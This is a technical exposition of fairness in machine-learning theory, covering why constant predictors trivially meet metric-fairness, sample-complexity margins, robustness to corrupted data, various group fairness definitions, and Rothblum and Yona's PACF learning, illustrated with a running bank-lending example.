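Oneto and Chiappa loosen the fairness limit, as does *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). Rothblum and Yona tighten it to prove that fair and accurate learning is possible. Given enough examples, their algorithm's output is therefore (α, γ)-fair with no extra margin, except with probability δ. In return, it only has to be about as accurate as the best predictor that meets a somewhat stricter fairness standard. This fits their view of fairness as a hard requirement that a regulator might impose.

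The margins can be large for small groups. For a group with n examples, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* bounds the gap between sample and population by

2/√n + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

plus a term that depends on the hypothesis class. With δ = 0.05, the two terms shown add up to 0.034 for a group of 10,000 and to 0.34 for a group of 100. A guarantee of this kind is compatible with frequent violations at realistic sample sizes. Thomas and colleagues trained classifiers on the student records under five group definitions of fairness. Fairlearn, a tool based on the reductions method, violated at least one of them, as did another method without a safety test. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five.

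Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, argue that nobody should claim to have learned a fair predictor until each subgroup has enough examples. They applied Rothblum and Yona's bound to subgroups in a census dataset. Because the bound leaves a constant unspecified, they could only rank the subgroups by how many examples each needs. Black men ranked highest, but the data contained only 2,616 of them, compared with 19,174 white men. A second dataset, on German credit applicants, contained no single women, so Balashankar and Lees recommend collecting more data or, where that isn't feasible, human intervention.

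## Why a learner that ignores its data is perfectly fair

Directly after defining a fair learning algorithm, Rothblum and Yona observe that a learner can meet the definition by disregarding its sample and always outputting the same constant predictor, such as h(x) = 1 for everyone. They conclude that fair learning is "in itself, trivial". The argument has four steps:

1. A constant predictor gives any two people the same number, so |h(x) − h(x')| = 0 for every pair.
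2. Distances are never negative, so a difference of 0 is within the limit under every metric. The metric-fairness loss is therefore 0 in every population, even without slack.
3. The definition of a fair learner requires only that the output have a low metric-fairness loss.
4. The learner is free to output a constant predictor.

This learner is therefore (0, 0)-fair, needs no examples and never fails. The definition excludes α = γ = 0, but this doesn't matter, because a predictor with zero loss at γ = 0 also has zero loss at every larger γ.

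A learner that ignores its data can't succeed at PAC learning if two members of the hypothesis class give different labels to some description x. If the learner always gives x the number 0.7, its error is 0.3 when everyone in the population has description x and repays, and 0.7 when they all default. Whatever number it gives x, one of these two errors is at least 1/2, and a larger sample doesn't help because the learner ignores it. The metric-fairness loss doesn't depend on the labels, so no population can make a constant predictor unfair in this way.

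### Fair predictors that vary from person to person

A predictor doesn't have to be constant to be fair without data. Choose a person x₀ before seeing any records, and let h(x) = d(x, x₀), the distance from x to that person. If the metric satisfies the triangle inequality, then

d(x, x₀) ≤ d(x, x') + d(x', x₀),

so h(x) exceeds h(x') by at most d(x, x'). Swapping x and x' gives the same limit in the other direction, so h is perfectly metric-fair.

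In the earlier example with scores between 0 and 1, choosing an x₀ with a score of 0 gives h(s) = s, and choosing one with a score of 1 gives h(s) = 1 − s, which is just as fair. Applicants repay if their score is at least 1/2, so the first predictor has an error of 0.25 and the second an error of 0.75. Every constant predictor has an error of 0.5. Without data, the learner cannot know whether applicants with high or low scores repay.

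Dwork and colleagues note that their framework doesn't strictly need the triangle inequality, but without it this construction can fail. Suppose Bob is at distance 0.1 from both Ann and Carol, but Ann and Carol are at distance 1 from each other. If x₀ is Ann, Bob receives 0.1 and Carol receives 1, so they differ by 0.9 despite being only 0.1 apart. For a finite population, we can fix this by measuring distance along the shortest chain of people. Carol is then at distance 0.2 from Ann, through Bob, and receives 0.2. Chain distances satisfy the triangle inequality and never exceed the original ones, so the repaired predictor is perfectly fair under the original metric.

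These predictors depend on the metric. A learner without access to the data or the metric can guarantee perfect fairness only by outputting a constant predictor, because the metric might assign distance 0 to every pair of people.

Ignoring the data does not by itself make a learner fair. A learner that always outputs the hard cut-off at 1/2 also ignores its data, and at γ = 0.1 it treats 49 percent of pairs unfairly. A learner can also use its data and still be perfectly fair, for example by giving everyone the more common label in its sample.

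### When the class contains no constant

A proper learner can use a constant predictor only if its hypothesis class contains one. The classes for which Rothblum and Yona construct efficient learners each contain one. In their linear class, h(x) = (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2, where x is a list of features, w is a list of weights, and ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. Setting all the weights to zero makes the prediction 1/2 for everyone. Zero weights also predict 1/2 for everyone in their logistic class, which passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve.

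Fairness may be impossible for a proper learner if the class contains no constant predictor. If the class contains only the hard cut-off and the ramp from the earlier example, no proper learner is (0.01, 0.1)-fair, because both predictors have a loss of about one half when scores are uniformly distributed.

In other classes, a learner can be fair but needs data to do so. Suppose a bank sorts applicants into ten occupations, and the metric sets the distance between two people to 0 if they share an occupation and 1 otherwise. The class has ten predictors, one for each occupation. Each predictor gives 0.5 to everyone outside its occupation, and gives members of its occupation 1 if their account number is odd and 0 if it is even. If the occupation makes up a fraction p of the population, the predictor's loss is at most p²/2.

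The smallest occupation makes up at most a tenth of the population, so its predictor has a loss of at most 0.005. But a proper learner that ignores its data cannot identify that occupation. If it always picks the same predictor, its loss is 0.5 when everyone has the corresponding occupation and half of the account numbers are odd. If it picks at random, it has at least a one in ten chance of picking some particular predictor, and that predictor is unfair in some population. A learner that picks the predictor for the rarest occupation in its sample does meet the definition with α = 0.01, and by Hoeffding's inequality, 1,910 examples are enough for a failure probability of 1 percent. So fair learning can require data even without an accuracy goal.

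### Corrupted data and a class without constants

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study how much corrupted data can harm fair learning. They consider yes-or-no predictors and two definitions of group fairness, statistical parity and equal opportunity. They point out that if the class of predictors contains a constant, a learner that always returns it is perfectly fair by both definitions, however the data is corrupted. They therefore constructed a class without constants to prove that corruption can make unfairness unavoidable.

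In this model, an adversary controls each record independently with probability c. The adversary knows the learner and the population, and can replace the records it controls with anything. For statistical parity, unfairness is measured by the parity gap, the difference between the two groups' probabilities of receiving label 1.

Suppose that c is 1 percent and that a minority makes up 10 percent of the population. There are four possible descriptions and two predictors, h₀ and h₁. The learner faces one of two populations but doesn't know which:

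| Description | Share of people | Population 0 | Population 1 | h₀ | h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 89.5% | majority, label 1 | majority, label 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 9.5% | minority, label 0 | minority, label 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.5% | minority, label 1 | majority, label 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0.5% | majority, label 0 | minority, label 1 | 0 | 1 |

In population 0, h₀ labels everyone correctly. It gives label 1 to 5.1 percent of the minority and 99.4 percent of the majority, so its parity gap is 0.944. h₁ gives label 1 to nobody in the minority and everybody in the majority, so its gap is 1. Choosing h₁ instead of h₀ therefore adds about 0.056 to the gap and 0.010 to the error. In population 1, the roles of the two predictors are swapped.

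The adversary uses its records to hide which population the data come from. It replaces half of them with records of people described by x₃ and half with records of people described by x₄, and gives these people the group and label they would have in the other population. For each description, genuine and forged records then each make up 0.5 percent of the data, and the corrupted data have exactly the same distribution in both cases.

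Suppose the learner outputs h₁ with probability r on such data. It is then wrong with probability r in population 0 and with probability 1 − r in population 1, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more. Collecting more records doesn't help, because they look the same in both populations.

Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem covers every minority share p up to one half and every corruption rate c below one half. There is a class of two predictors such that, for any proper learner, some population and adversary force both of the following with probability at least 1/2:

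- The parity gap exceeds that of the better predictor by at least c/(2p(1 − p)(1 − c)), or by 1 if that is smaller.
- The error exceeds that of the better predictor by at least c/(1 − c), or by 2p(1 − p) if that is smaller.

The excess gap is larger for smaller minorities. An excess of 0.056 may seem modest, particularly since even the better predictor treats the two groups very differently. But with 1 percent of the data corrupted, the excess is 0.51 for a minority of 1 percent and 1 for a minority of 0.5 percent. An excess of 1 means that the class contains a predictor with no error and no parity gap, but the adversary can make the learner choose one with the largest possible gap.

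In a second construction, the learner's output is unfair even though it has the lowest error in the class. For a minority of 10 percent, the excess gap is at least 0.05, and a bank that tested only for accuracy would not detect it.

Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that simple learners can keep the damage within a constant factor of these lower bounds, but the constants are large. In the example with a 10 percent minority, the lower bound on the combined excess in error and parity gap is 0.066. For a learner that minimises the sum of the two, the upper bound they prove is 0.95, even with unlimited data.

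Adding the constant predictor h(x) = 1 to the class would change the result. A learner could output h without looking at the data, and h would have a parity gap of 0 and an error of 10 percent in both populations, since a tenth of the people in each have label 0.

### Mixing a predictor with a coin

The lower bound applies only to proper learners. In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) let the learner use a randomized predictor outside the class. With some probability, this predictor ignores the person's description and flips a biased coin. Otherwise, it follows a member of the class. If it always flips the coin, it is a constant predictor. The learner can choose different probabilities for each group to bring the groups' rates of label 1 together without discarding everything it has learned.

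Blum and colleagues proved that, for statistical parity, corruption then raises the error by at most a constant times c, the best possible rate even without a fairness requirement. For equal opportunity, the increase can be proportional to √c, and they showed that no learner can avoid this in general.

Blum and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Konstantinov and Lampert's. Blum and colleagues assume that some member of the class is perfectly fair, which is not true of the class in the 10 percent example. They also require the output to be fair on the corrupted data, which can differ from the true population. By their bound, with c at 1 percent, the measured rate of label 1 can be off by up to 0.092 in a minority of 10 percent and by up to 0.011 in the majority. A predictor with no gap on the corrupted data could therefore have a true gap of about 0.1.

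Choosing a hypothesis outside the class can help against corrupted data even without a fairness requirement. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), proper learners can achieve the lowest error possible with deterministic outputs, but an improper learner is needed to achieve the lowest error possible with randomised outputs.

Mixing a predictor with a coin flip can also make it approximately metric-fair. Suppose the mixture follows h with probability 0.1 and otherwise flips a fair coin. Each person then receives 0.1·h(x) + 0.45, so no two people's numbers differ by more than 0.1. The mixture is therefore (0, 0.1)-fair under every metric, whatever h is.

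### The parallel with private learning

Private learning has a similar trivial solution. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) studies learners that must satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much their output reveals about any one person in the sample. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one person's record multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. An algorithm that ignores its records has the same output probabilities whatever the records are, so it is differentially private with ε = 0.

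In one survey technique for protecting privacy, respondents answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. A truthful answer is twice as likely as a false one, so ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. If 20 percent of people would truthfully say yes, about 40 percent of the answers will be yes, and the researcher can estimate the true percentage from this figure. If respondents instead told the truth with probability 1/2, ε would be 0 and privacy would be perfect, but about half of the answers would be yes whatever the truth was, so the researcher would learn nothing from them.

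Like PACF learning, private PAC learning combines two conditions. The learner must be differentially private and must PAC learn the class. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues call these "qualitatively different requirements", because privacy must hold for any records, while accuracy only has to hold for random samples. Rothblum and Yona's two conditions are more alike, since both concern the population the sample came from.

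Dwork and colleagues showed that differential privacy is a special case of their fairness condition, with databases in place of people. The distance between two databases is ε times the number of records in which they differ, and the condition compares output probabilities by their ratio instead of their difference. An algorithm that ignores its database then corresponds to a constant predictor.

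For a finite class, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues' general method chooses each predictor with probability proportional to exp(−εk/2), where k is the number of mistakes it makes on the sample. With ε = 0.1, a predictor that makes 100 fewer mistakes than another is about 148 times as likely to be chosen. With ε = 0, all predictors are equally likely, so the learner ignores its data. For a thousand predictors, an error tolerance of 5 percent and a failure probability of 1 percent, their bound on the number of examples needed is about 28,000 at ε = 0.1 and 138,000 at ε = 0.01. The bound grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

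For some infinite classes, no number of examples is enough for a differentially private learner. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) shows this for classes such as thresholds, which are cut-offs like the one in the score example. Thresholds are easy to learn in the ordinary PAC setting, but no differentially private learner can learn them over an infinite range of scores, even if it is improper and the privacy condition is slightly relaxed.

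Perfect privacy also restricts a learner more than perfect fairness does. With ε = 0, replacing a record cannot change the output probabilities. Since replacing records one at a time can turn any sample into any other of the same size, the learner has to ignore its data. A perfectly fair learner can use its data to choose among fair predictors. In the score example, it could compare h(s) = s with h(s) = 1 − s on its sample and output the one with the lower training error. With enough examples, it would almost always choose h(s) = s, which has half the error of a constant predictor.

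## Which fairness definitions a constant predictor meets and which it fails

A constant predictor trivially satisfies metric-fairness because it treats everyone the same, but it fails some other well-known definitions of fairness.

Suppose a bank's applicants belong to two equally large groups, A and B. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who would repay a loan, is 60 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. A constant predictor gives everyone label 1 with the same probability c. The bank grants every loan if c = 1, refuses every loan if c = 0, and flips a fair coin for each applicant if c = 1/2.

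Besides the definitions introduced earlier, the table below covers these:

- Counterfactual fairness: each person would have the same probability of receiving label 1 if they had belonged to the other group, according to a model of cause and effect.
- Equal accuracy: the error is the same in both groups.
- Sufficiency: a decision means the same in each group. Among people who receive the same label, the share who would repay doesn't depend on the group.

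| Definition | Which constants pass | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Metric-fairness | All | Any two people's numbers differ by c − c = 0, and no distance is below 0. |
| Statistical parity | All | Both groups receive label 1 with probability c. |
| Equal opportunity | All | People who would repay receive label 1 with probability c in both groups. |
| Equalised odds | All | The same is true of people who would default. |
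| Counterfactual fairness | All | Changing a person's group leaves c unchanged. |
| Equal accuracy | Only c = 1/2 | The errors are 0.6 − 0.2c in A and 0.3 + 0.4c in B. |
| Sufficiency | None | Among people with the same label, 60 percent would repay in A and 30 percent in B. |

Equalised odds requires that, among people with the same true label, decision rates are equal across groups. Sufficiency requires that, among people who receive the same decision, the rates of true labels are equal across groups. A constant predictor gives everyone the same decision, so it always satisfies equalised odds, but it satisfies sufficiency only if the groups have equal base rates.

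Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, describe a property that helps to identify which definitions a constant predictor can satisfy. They call a loss unambiguous if only one prediction minimises it whenever everyone in the population has the same description. Losses for individual fairness fail this test, as does the false positive rate (the share of people with true label 0 who receive label 1), because always predicting 0 minimises them whatever the labels are. However, a constant predictor that gives everyone label 1 with probability c has a false positive rate of c and a false negative rate of 1 − c, so the average of the two rates is always 1/2, and any informative predictor can do better.

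### Equal errors

Always predicting 1 misclassifies 40 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B. Always predicting 0 misclassifies 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. A coin flip misclassifies half of each group on average, so it is equally accurate for both groups even though its predictions carry no information about anyone.

Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, require equal error rates for individuals instead of groups. They assume that each person faces many decisions, as internet users do when advertisers choose what to show them, and nearly everyone must have about the same error rate averaged over these decisions. Always predicting 1 fails if people differ in how often their true label is 1. Someone with label 1 in 90 percent of the tasks has an error rate of 0.1, and someone with label 1 in 10 percent has an error rate of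 0.9. A coin flip gives both an error rate of 0.5. Kearns and colleagues therefore assume that the hypothesis class contains both constants, 0 and 1, so that a learner can always meet the fairness condition by mixing them equally.

### More groups

An unfair rule can easily satisfy a definition that compares only two groups. Kearns and colleagues repeat an example of a society split evenly between men and women and between blue and green people. A rule that jails all blue men and all green women, and nobody else, has the same false positive rate for both sexes and both colours. Comparing the four combinations of sex and colour as well would reveal the unfairness.

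A constant predictor still satisfies a parity definition when more groups are added to it, but fewer and fewer other predictors do. If every possible description x counts as its own group, statistical parity requires h(x) to be the same for every x, so only constant predictors satisfy it. Rothblum and Yona warn that with a rich collection of groups, parity may be achievable only through trivial predictions or by deliberately predicting worse for some groups.

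### Sufficiency and its degenerate cases

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, study sufficiency for yes-or-no decisions. The condition is

Pr[ y = 1 | decision r, group a ] = Pr[ y = 1 | decision r ]

for every decision r and group a that occur together with positive probability.

If the bank accepts everyone, the only decision is "accept". The left-hand side is 0.6 for group A and 0.3 for group B, and the right-hand side is 0.45, so the condition fails. If the bank flips coins, the condition fails for both decisions.

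Predictive parity, a condition closely related to sufficiency, requires the share of accepted people who would repay to be the same in both groups, and likewise the share of rejected people. The two conditions are equivalent when decisions vary within each group. When a bank accepts everyone, however, the share among rejected people is undefined, so predictive parity cannot be stated. Sufficiency is still well defined, so it can rule out a constant predictor.

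Sufficiency applies only to combinations of group and decision that occur, so a predictor can meet it by giving each group a different decision. Suppose the bank accepts everyone in group A and rejects everyone in group B. All accepted people belong to A, so the share of them who would repay is 0.6 whether or not we specify the group. All rejected people belong to B, so their share is likewise 0.3. Sufficiency holds because nobody in the other group received the same decision. Benger and Ligett point out that sufficiency can therefore be achieved in every population, though only in a trivial way.

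The bank would also pass if it did the opposite, rejecting everyone in group A and accepting everyone in group B, although A's members are twice as likely to repay. Either way, the bank violates equal opportunity as badly as possible, since it accepts every creditworthy person in one group and none in the other.

Part of the sufficiency condition becomes vacuous if the decision is constant in even one group. Suppose half of group A has a 90 percent chance of repaying and the other half a 30 percent chance, while the average chance in group B is 30 percent. The bank accepts the first half of A and rejects everyone else. Of the people it rejects, 30 percent would repay in each group. It accepts nobody in B, so the groups' repayment rates among accepted people cannot be compared. Sufficiency therefore holds even if some members of B also have a 90 percent chance of repaying.

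To close the loophole, a regulator could require the bank to accept and reject some people in each group. Flipping coins within the groups would then fail sufficiency, because the base rates differ. Benger and Ligett impose this restriction in their main analysis, and their results suggest that a rule can meet both requirements with little loss of accuracy. On credit-score data, the most accurate rule was right 88.2 percent of the time. Of the people it accepted, 91 percent of white applicants and 79 percent of Black applicants were creditworthy. The best rule that satisfied sufficiency raised the figure for Black applicants to 91 percent and was right 86.8 percent of the time.

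### Multicalibration

A predictor is calibrated if, among people who receive the number v, a share v has label 1. For example, it rains on 80 percent of the days for which a calibrated weather forecast gives an 80 percent chance of rain. A constant predictor can be calibrated. In the bank example, a predictor that gives every applicant 0.45 is calibrated because 45 percent of them would repay.

Multicalibration requires approximate calibration within every group in a chosen collection. If the collection contains A and B, every constant predictor is off by at least 0.15 in one of them. A predictor that gives everyone in A 0.6 and everyone in B 0.3 passes, even though it is constant within each group. To exclude it, we can add another group, such as people with a steady income. If 80 percent of the steady earners in A would repay, 0.6 is too low for them.

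As Rothblum and Yona note, people's true probabilities satisfy multicalibration for any choice of groups. Adding groups to multicalibration therefore excludes uninformative predictors but never the best one, which is the opposite of what happens when groups are added to a parity definition.

### Competing with the best predictor for each group

Ordinary agnostic learning averages the error over the whole population, so a learner can succeed while doing badly on a small group. Multi-group agnostic learning, which Rothblum and Yona define for general loss functions, compares the learner with the best predictor in the hypothesis class H separately for each group. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output h must satisfy

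error of h on g ≤ (lowest error on g of any predictor in H) + ε

for every group g in the collection that makes up at least a chosen fraction of the population. The best predictor in H may differ from group to group.

Requiring a predictor's error on each group to be within ε of the best in H for that group can exclude every constant, even when H contains only constants. Let H consist of "always 0" and "always 1". The best predictor for group A is "always 1", with an error of 0.4, and the best for group B is "always 0", with an error of 0.3. A constant c meets the requirement for group A only if c ≥ 1 − 5ε and for group B only if c ≤ 2.5ε, so no constant meets both when ε is below about 0.13. The learner then has to go outside H and predict 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

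A learner can always combine the best predictors in this way when groups don't overlap, but someone who belongs to two groups may need two different predictions. Rothblum and Yona proved that, for unambiguous losses, this conflict cannot arise exactly when the best prediction for each person depends only on that person's description and probability of having label 1, not on who else is in the population. Ordinary error meets this condition.

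A loss that combines error with metric-fairness does not, because whether a predictor treats one person fairly depends on how it treats others. The following case has the same structure as their counterexample. All members of a group S are at distance 0 from each other. A tenth of them, the subgroup T, have label 1, and the rest have label 0. The loss is the error plus the metric-fairness loss with no slack.

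- If everyone receives 0, the loss on S is 0.1, all of it from errors about T.
- If the members of T receive 1 and the others 0, there are no errors, but 18 percent of the pairs in S are unfair, so the loss on S is 0.18.

Giving T's members 0 is better for S as a whole, but giving them 1 is better for T and brings T's loss down to 0. No predictor comes close to the best loss for both groups. We therefore can't simply add metric-fairness to the accuracy loss and ask for the best result in every group.

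The guarantee also depends on who chooses the groups and the class H of predictors. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that a decision-maker who wants to discriminate could delete the features that identify a group, or fill H with predictors that are bad for that group.

### Minimising the worst group's error

Minimax group error is a weaker goal, which is to find the predictor whose largest error on any group is as small as possible. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (2023) uses this kind of benchmark for a harder problem, in which an adversary can alter the inputs, and contrasts it with multi-group learning. If the groups don't overlap, its algorithm repeatedly adjusts the groups' weights and trains a new predictor each time. With g groups, after a number of rounds proportional to ln(g)/ε², the predictors' average loss on the training data is within ε of the benchmark for every group.

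In the bank's case, suppose H also contains the rule that predicts 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Its error is 0.4 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so the minimax benchmark is 0.4. A coin flip fails to meet this benchmark because its error is 0.5 in both groups. A predictor with an error of 0.4 in both groups meets it, even though multi-group learning would require an error close to 0.3 for group B.

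If H contains only the two constants, the benchmark rises to 0.6, the larger of the two group errors of "always 0". A coin flip has an error of 0.5 in each group, so it beats this benchmark. Minimax learning therefore rules out an uninformative predictor only if H contains a sufficiently better one.

### Fair-PAC learning

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, combines the groups' losses into a single number called malfare, which measures overall harm. Cousins starts from axioms that a fair measure of harm should satisfy. One is that malfare rises whenever one group's loss rises and no other group's loss falls. Another is that malfare doesn't rise when the groups' losses move closer to their average and the average stays the same. Cousins proved that, together with some conditions on symmetry, continuity and scale, these axioms leave only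 the power means

M(R₁, …, R_g; w) = (w₁R₁ᵖ + … + w_gR_gᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1.

Here Rᵢ is the expected loss in group i, and the weights wᵢ, which might represent the groups' sizes, are positive and sum to 1. When p = 1, malfare is the weighted average loss. As p grows, the worst-off group counts for more, and in the limit malfare is the largest loss of any group, as in minimax learning.

A hypothesis class H is fair-PAC learnable for a given loss function if there are a learner and a function m(ε, δ, g) with the following property. For every number of groups g, every distribution for each group, all weights w, every malfare function M that satisfies the axioms, every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, the learner uses at most m(ε, δ, g) examples and outputs a predictor h in H such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

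M(R₁(h), …, R_g(h); w) ≤ inf M(R₁(h'), …, R_g(h'); w) + ε,

where the infimum is over all h' in H. The learner knows M and w, but m may not depend on them or on the distributions. (Cousins defines the property for a sequence of growing classes, and m then also depends on the position in the sequence.) With one group, the definition reduces to agnostic PAC learning.

The table shows the malfare of four predictors for the bank's two groups, with equal weights:

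| Predictor | Errors in A and B | p = 1 | p = 2 | Limit p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Always 0 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 for A, 0 for B | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

If H contains all four, a fair-PAC learner with a small ε has to output the last one, whatever p is. Fair-PAC learning has no separate fairness condition that a constant could satisfy by itself. If H contains only the first three, the learner outputs the constant with the lowest malfare, which is "always 0" for small p and the coin flip for large p.

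Sometimes an uninformative predictor is the best compromise. Cousins gives an example in which one group always wants outcome a, the other always wants b, and the goal is to minimise the larger of the two groups' losses. The best option is then to choose between a and b at random. An ordinary learner wouldn't find this option by giving one group's examples more weight, because with any unequal weights it would do best by always choosing the same outcome.

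The task is easier if some predictor in H has zero loss in every group. A learner can then pool the g groups in equal shares and run an ordinary PAC algorithm with tolerance ε/g. No group's loss can exceed g times the average, so every group's loss is at most ε. This argument fails without a perfect predictor, but Cousins proved that for yes-or-no classification, the same classes are learnable in the ordinary and fair senses if computing time doesn't matter.

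Cousins also trained linear classifiers on US census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, using values of p from 1 to 32. About 85 percent of the people in the data were white. At p = 1, the classifier did poorly on small and marginalised groups. As p rose, the loss fell first for the Black group and then, at larger p, for the Native American group, which made up 1 percent of the data. Losses on the training data generally rose for white and Asian people. The classifier also substantially overfitted the smallest groups, meaning that it did better on their training examples than on new ones.

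*Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) extends the definition from malfare, which measures harm, to welfare, which measures benefit. Maximising welfare is exponentially harder than minimising malfare when p or some group's weight is near 0, and at most polynomially harder otherwise.

### Is identical treatment fair?

We can also ask whether a fairness definition should allow constant predictors. Fleisher describes a system called Universal Rejection, which recommends that a college deny every application. It treats similar people similarly because it treats everyone the same, but applicants who could have succeeded at the college can rightly complain. For Fleisher, this is another reason why similar treatment cannot define fairness.

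This objection assumes that unlike cases deserve unlike treatment. Metric-fairness sets no minimum difference in treatment. Adding one would exclude constant predictors, but it would still allow a predictor that favours the applicants with the lowest scores. In the earlier example with scores between 0 and 1, h(s) = 1 − s does this while treating people exactly as differently as their distance allows. A definition that captures what strong applicants deserve has to specify who should be treated better, and a distance only measures how different two people are.

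One possible reply is that the college wrongs able applicants by denying them something they merit, which is a different complaint from unfairness. Ben-David and colleagues argue that fairness notions should be based on comparisons between people, and under Universal Rejection no applicant can point to anyone who received better treatment. On this view, the college would wrong a sole applicant in the same way.

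Identical treatment can also serve people badly when they want different things. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019), which Yona co-wrote, shows that metric-fairness can give the people it is meant to protect outcomes they like less. Suppose two equally qualified people are at distance 0, and one wants to see adverts for nursing jobs and the other for teaching jobs. Metric-fairness requires that both have the same probability of seeing each kind of advert. Showing each person the adverts they want violates this requirement as badly as possible, although neither would want to swap. Choosing by coin flip satisfies it but shows each of them the wrong adverts half the time.

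The levelling-down objection to definitions that require equality between groups is that a decision-maker can often satisfy them by making some people worse off and nobody better off. In the bank's case, the rule that gives 1 to group A and 0 to group B has errors of 0.4 and 0.3, so it fails equal accuracy. Replacing it with a coin flip equalizes the errors by raising both to 0.5. Someone who values equality for its own sake could say the coin flip is better in one respect, but it is hard to see which applicants it helps.

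An alternative is to set a minimum standard for every group. If the bank's error may not exceed 0.4 in either group, the original rule passes and the coin flip fails. Under Cousins's axioms, levelling down also never counts as an improvement, because malfare rises whenever one group's loss rises and no other group's falls. Minimax error, the limiting case of malfare, does not always penalise levelling down, since raising group B's error from 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the largest error unchanged.

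Defenders of metric-fairness can answer that it was never meant to be the only requirement. Dwork and colleagues paired it with a measure of usefulness for choosing among the fair predictors. On this view, Fleisher's example counts against treating metric-fairness as a complete definition of fairness, but not against using it as a constraint on a useful predictor.

How well an accuracy goal rules out Universal Rejection depends on whose interests the goal reflects, and in this framework the decision-maker can choose the measure. If a college loses money on every student it admits, Universal Rejection minimises its loss and satisfies the fairness constraint. If the measure is instead the probability of a wrong label, and applicants would succeed when their score is at least 1/2, the predictor h(s) = s is equally fair and has half the error of Universal Rejection.

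## Requiring fairness and accuracy together

A constant predictor is fair under every metric, so a useful definition of fair learning must also set a standard of accuracy. Rothblum and Yona do this with probably approximately correct and fair (PACF) learning, which adds a fairness condition to agnostic PAC learning. A hypothesis class H is PACF learnable for a metric d if there are a learner and a function m(α, γ, δ, ε, ε_α, ε_γ) with the following property. For every distribution D and all values of the six tolerances between 0 and 1, the learner, given at least m examples, outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a predictor h that meets both of these conditions:

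- Fairness: h is (α, γ)-fair.
- Accuracy: error of h ≤ (lowest error of any (α − ε_α, γ − ε_γ)-fair predictor in H) + ε.

The accuracy condition compares the learner's output with the members of H that are (α − ε_α, γ − ε_γ)-fair. A learner that ignores its data and always outputs the same constant fails this condition if, in some population, one of those predictors has an error more than ε below the constant's.

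### What fairness costs in the running example

In the running example, where scores are uniformly distributed, the distance is |s − s'| and applicants repay if and only if their score is at least 1/2, the earlier predictors compare as follows:

| Predictor | Error | Metric-fairness loss at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0 |
| h(s) = s | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0.125 | 0.55 |
| Cut-off | 0 | 0.49 |

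No perfectly fair predictor has a lower error than h(s) = s. To prove this, pair each score s below 1/2 with the score s + 1/2. The first applicant defaults and the second repays, so their chances of a wrong label are h(s) and 1 − h(s + 1/2). These add up to

1 − (h(s + 1/2) − h(s)) ≥ 1 − 1/2 = 1/2,

because the two applicants are at distance 1/2. The average error within each pair is therefore at least 1/4. The pairs cover the whole population, so the error of h is at least 0.25.

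Some slack in the fairness condition allows a lower error. For example, the predictor h(s) = s can be modified by subtracting 0.05 for scores below 1/2 and adding 0.05 for the rest, with results kept between 0 and 1. Predictions for two applicants on the same side of 1/2 still differ by at most the distance between the applicants, and predictions for two on opposite sides differ by at most that distance plus 0.1. The new predictor is therefore (0, 0.1)-fair. An applicant with a score s between 1/2 and 0.95 now has a 0.95 − s chance of a wrong label, and one with a higher score has no chance of a wrong label. The errors for low scores are symmetric, so the total error is 0.45² = 0.2025.

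This is the lowest error that any (0, 0.1)-fair predictor can achieve. The scores 1/2 − t and 1/2 + t may receive numbers at most 2t + 0.1 apart, so their chances of a wrong label add up to at least 0.9 − 2t. Averaging over all such pairs gives 0.2025 again. By the same argument, the lowest possible error for any slack γ is (1 − γ)²/4, which is achieved by moving the numbers γ/2 away from the middle. At γ = 0.5 this is 0.0625, half the error of the ramp, although both predictors are (0, 0.5)-fair.

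The tolerance α helps less in this example. With α = 0.01, the bank can also correctly label the 0.5% of applicants closest to the middle, which reduces the error from 0.2025 to about 0.200.

### Why the comparison set is stricter

A sample gives only an estimate of the metric-fairness loss, so Rothblum and Yona's learner uses a stricter fairness standard on the sample. It therefore rejects some predictors that barely meet the original standard, and isn't guaranteed to match their accuracy.

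For infinite classes, the proof also needs a margin in the slack, because a tiny change to a predictor can greatly change its loss. For example, at γ = 0.1, moving the numbers 0.05 away from 1/2 gives a loss of 0, but moving them 0.0501 gives a loss of about 0.41, because most pairs on opposite sides of 1/2 then slightly exceed the limit.

Let H contain every predictor that moves the numbers by a fixed amount between 0 and 0.5, from h(s) = s to the cut-off. With α = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and ε_γ = 0.02, the best predictor in the comparison set moves the numbers by 0.04 and has an error of 0.2116. The learner may output the predictor with an error of 0.2025, but it only has to come within ε of 0.2116. As ε_γ shrinks, the best error in the comparison set approaches 0.2025.

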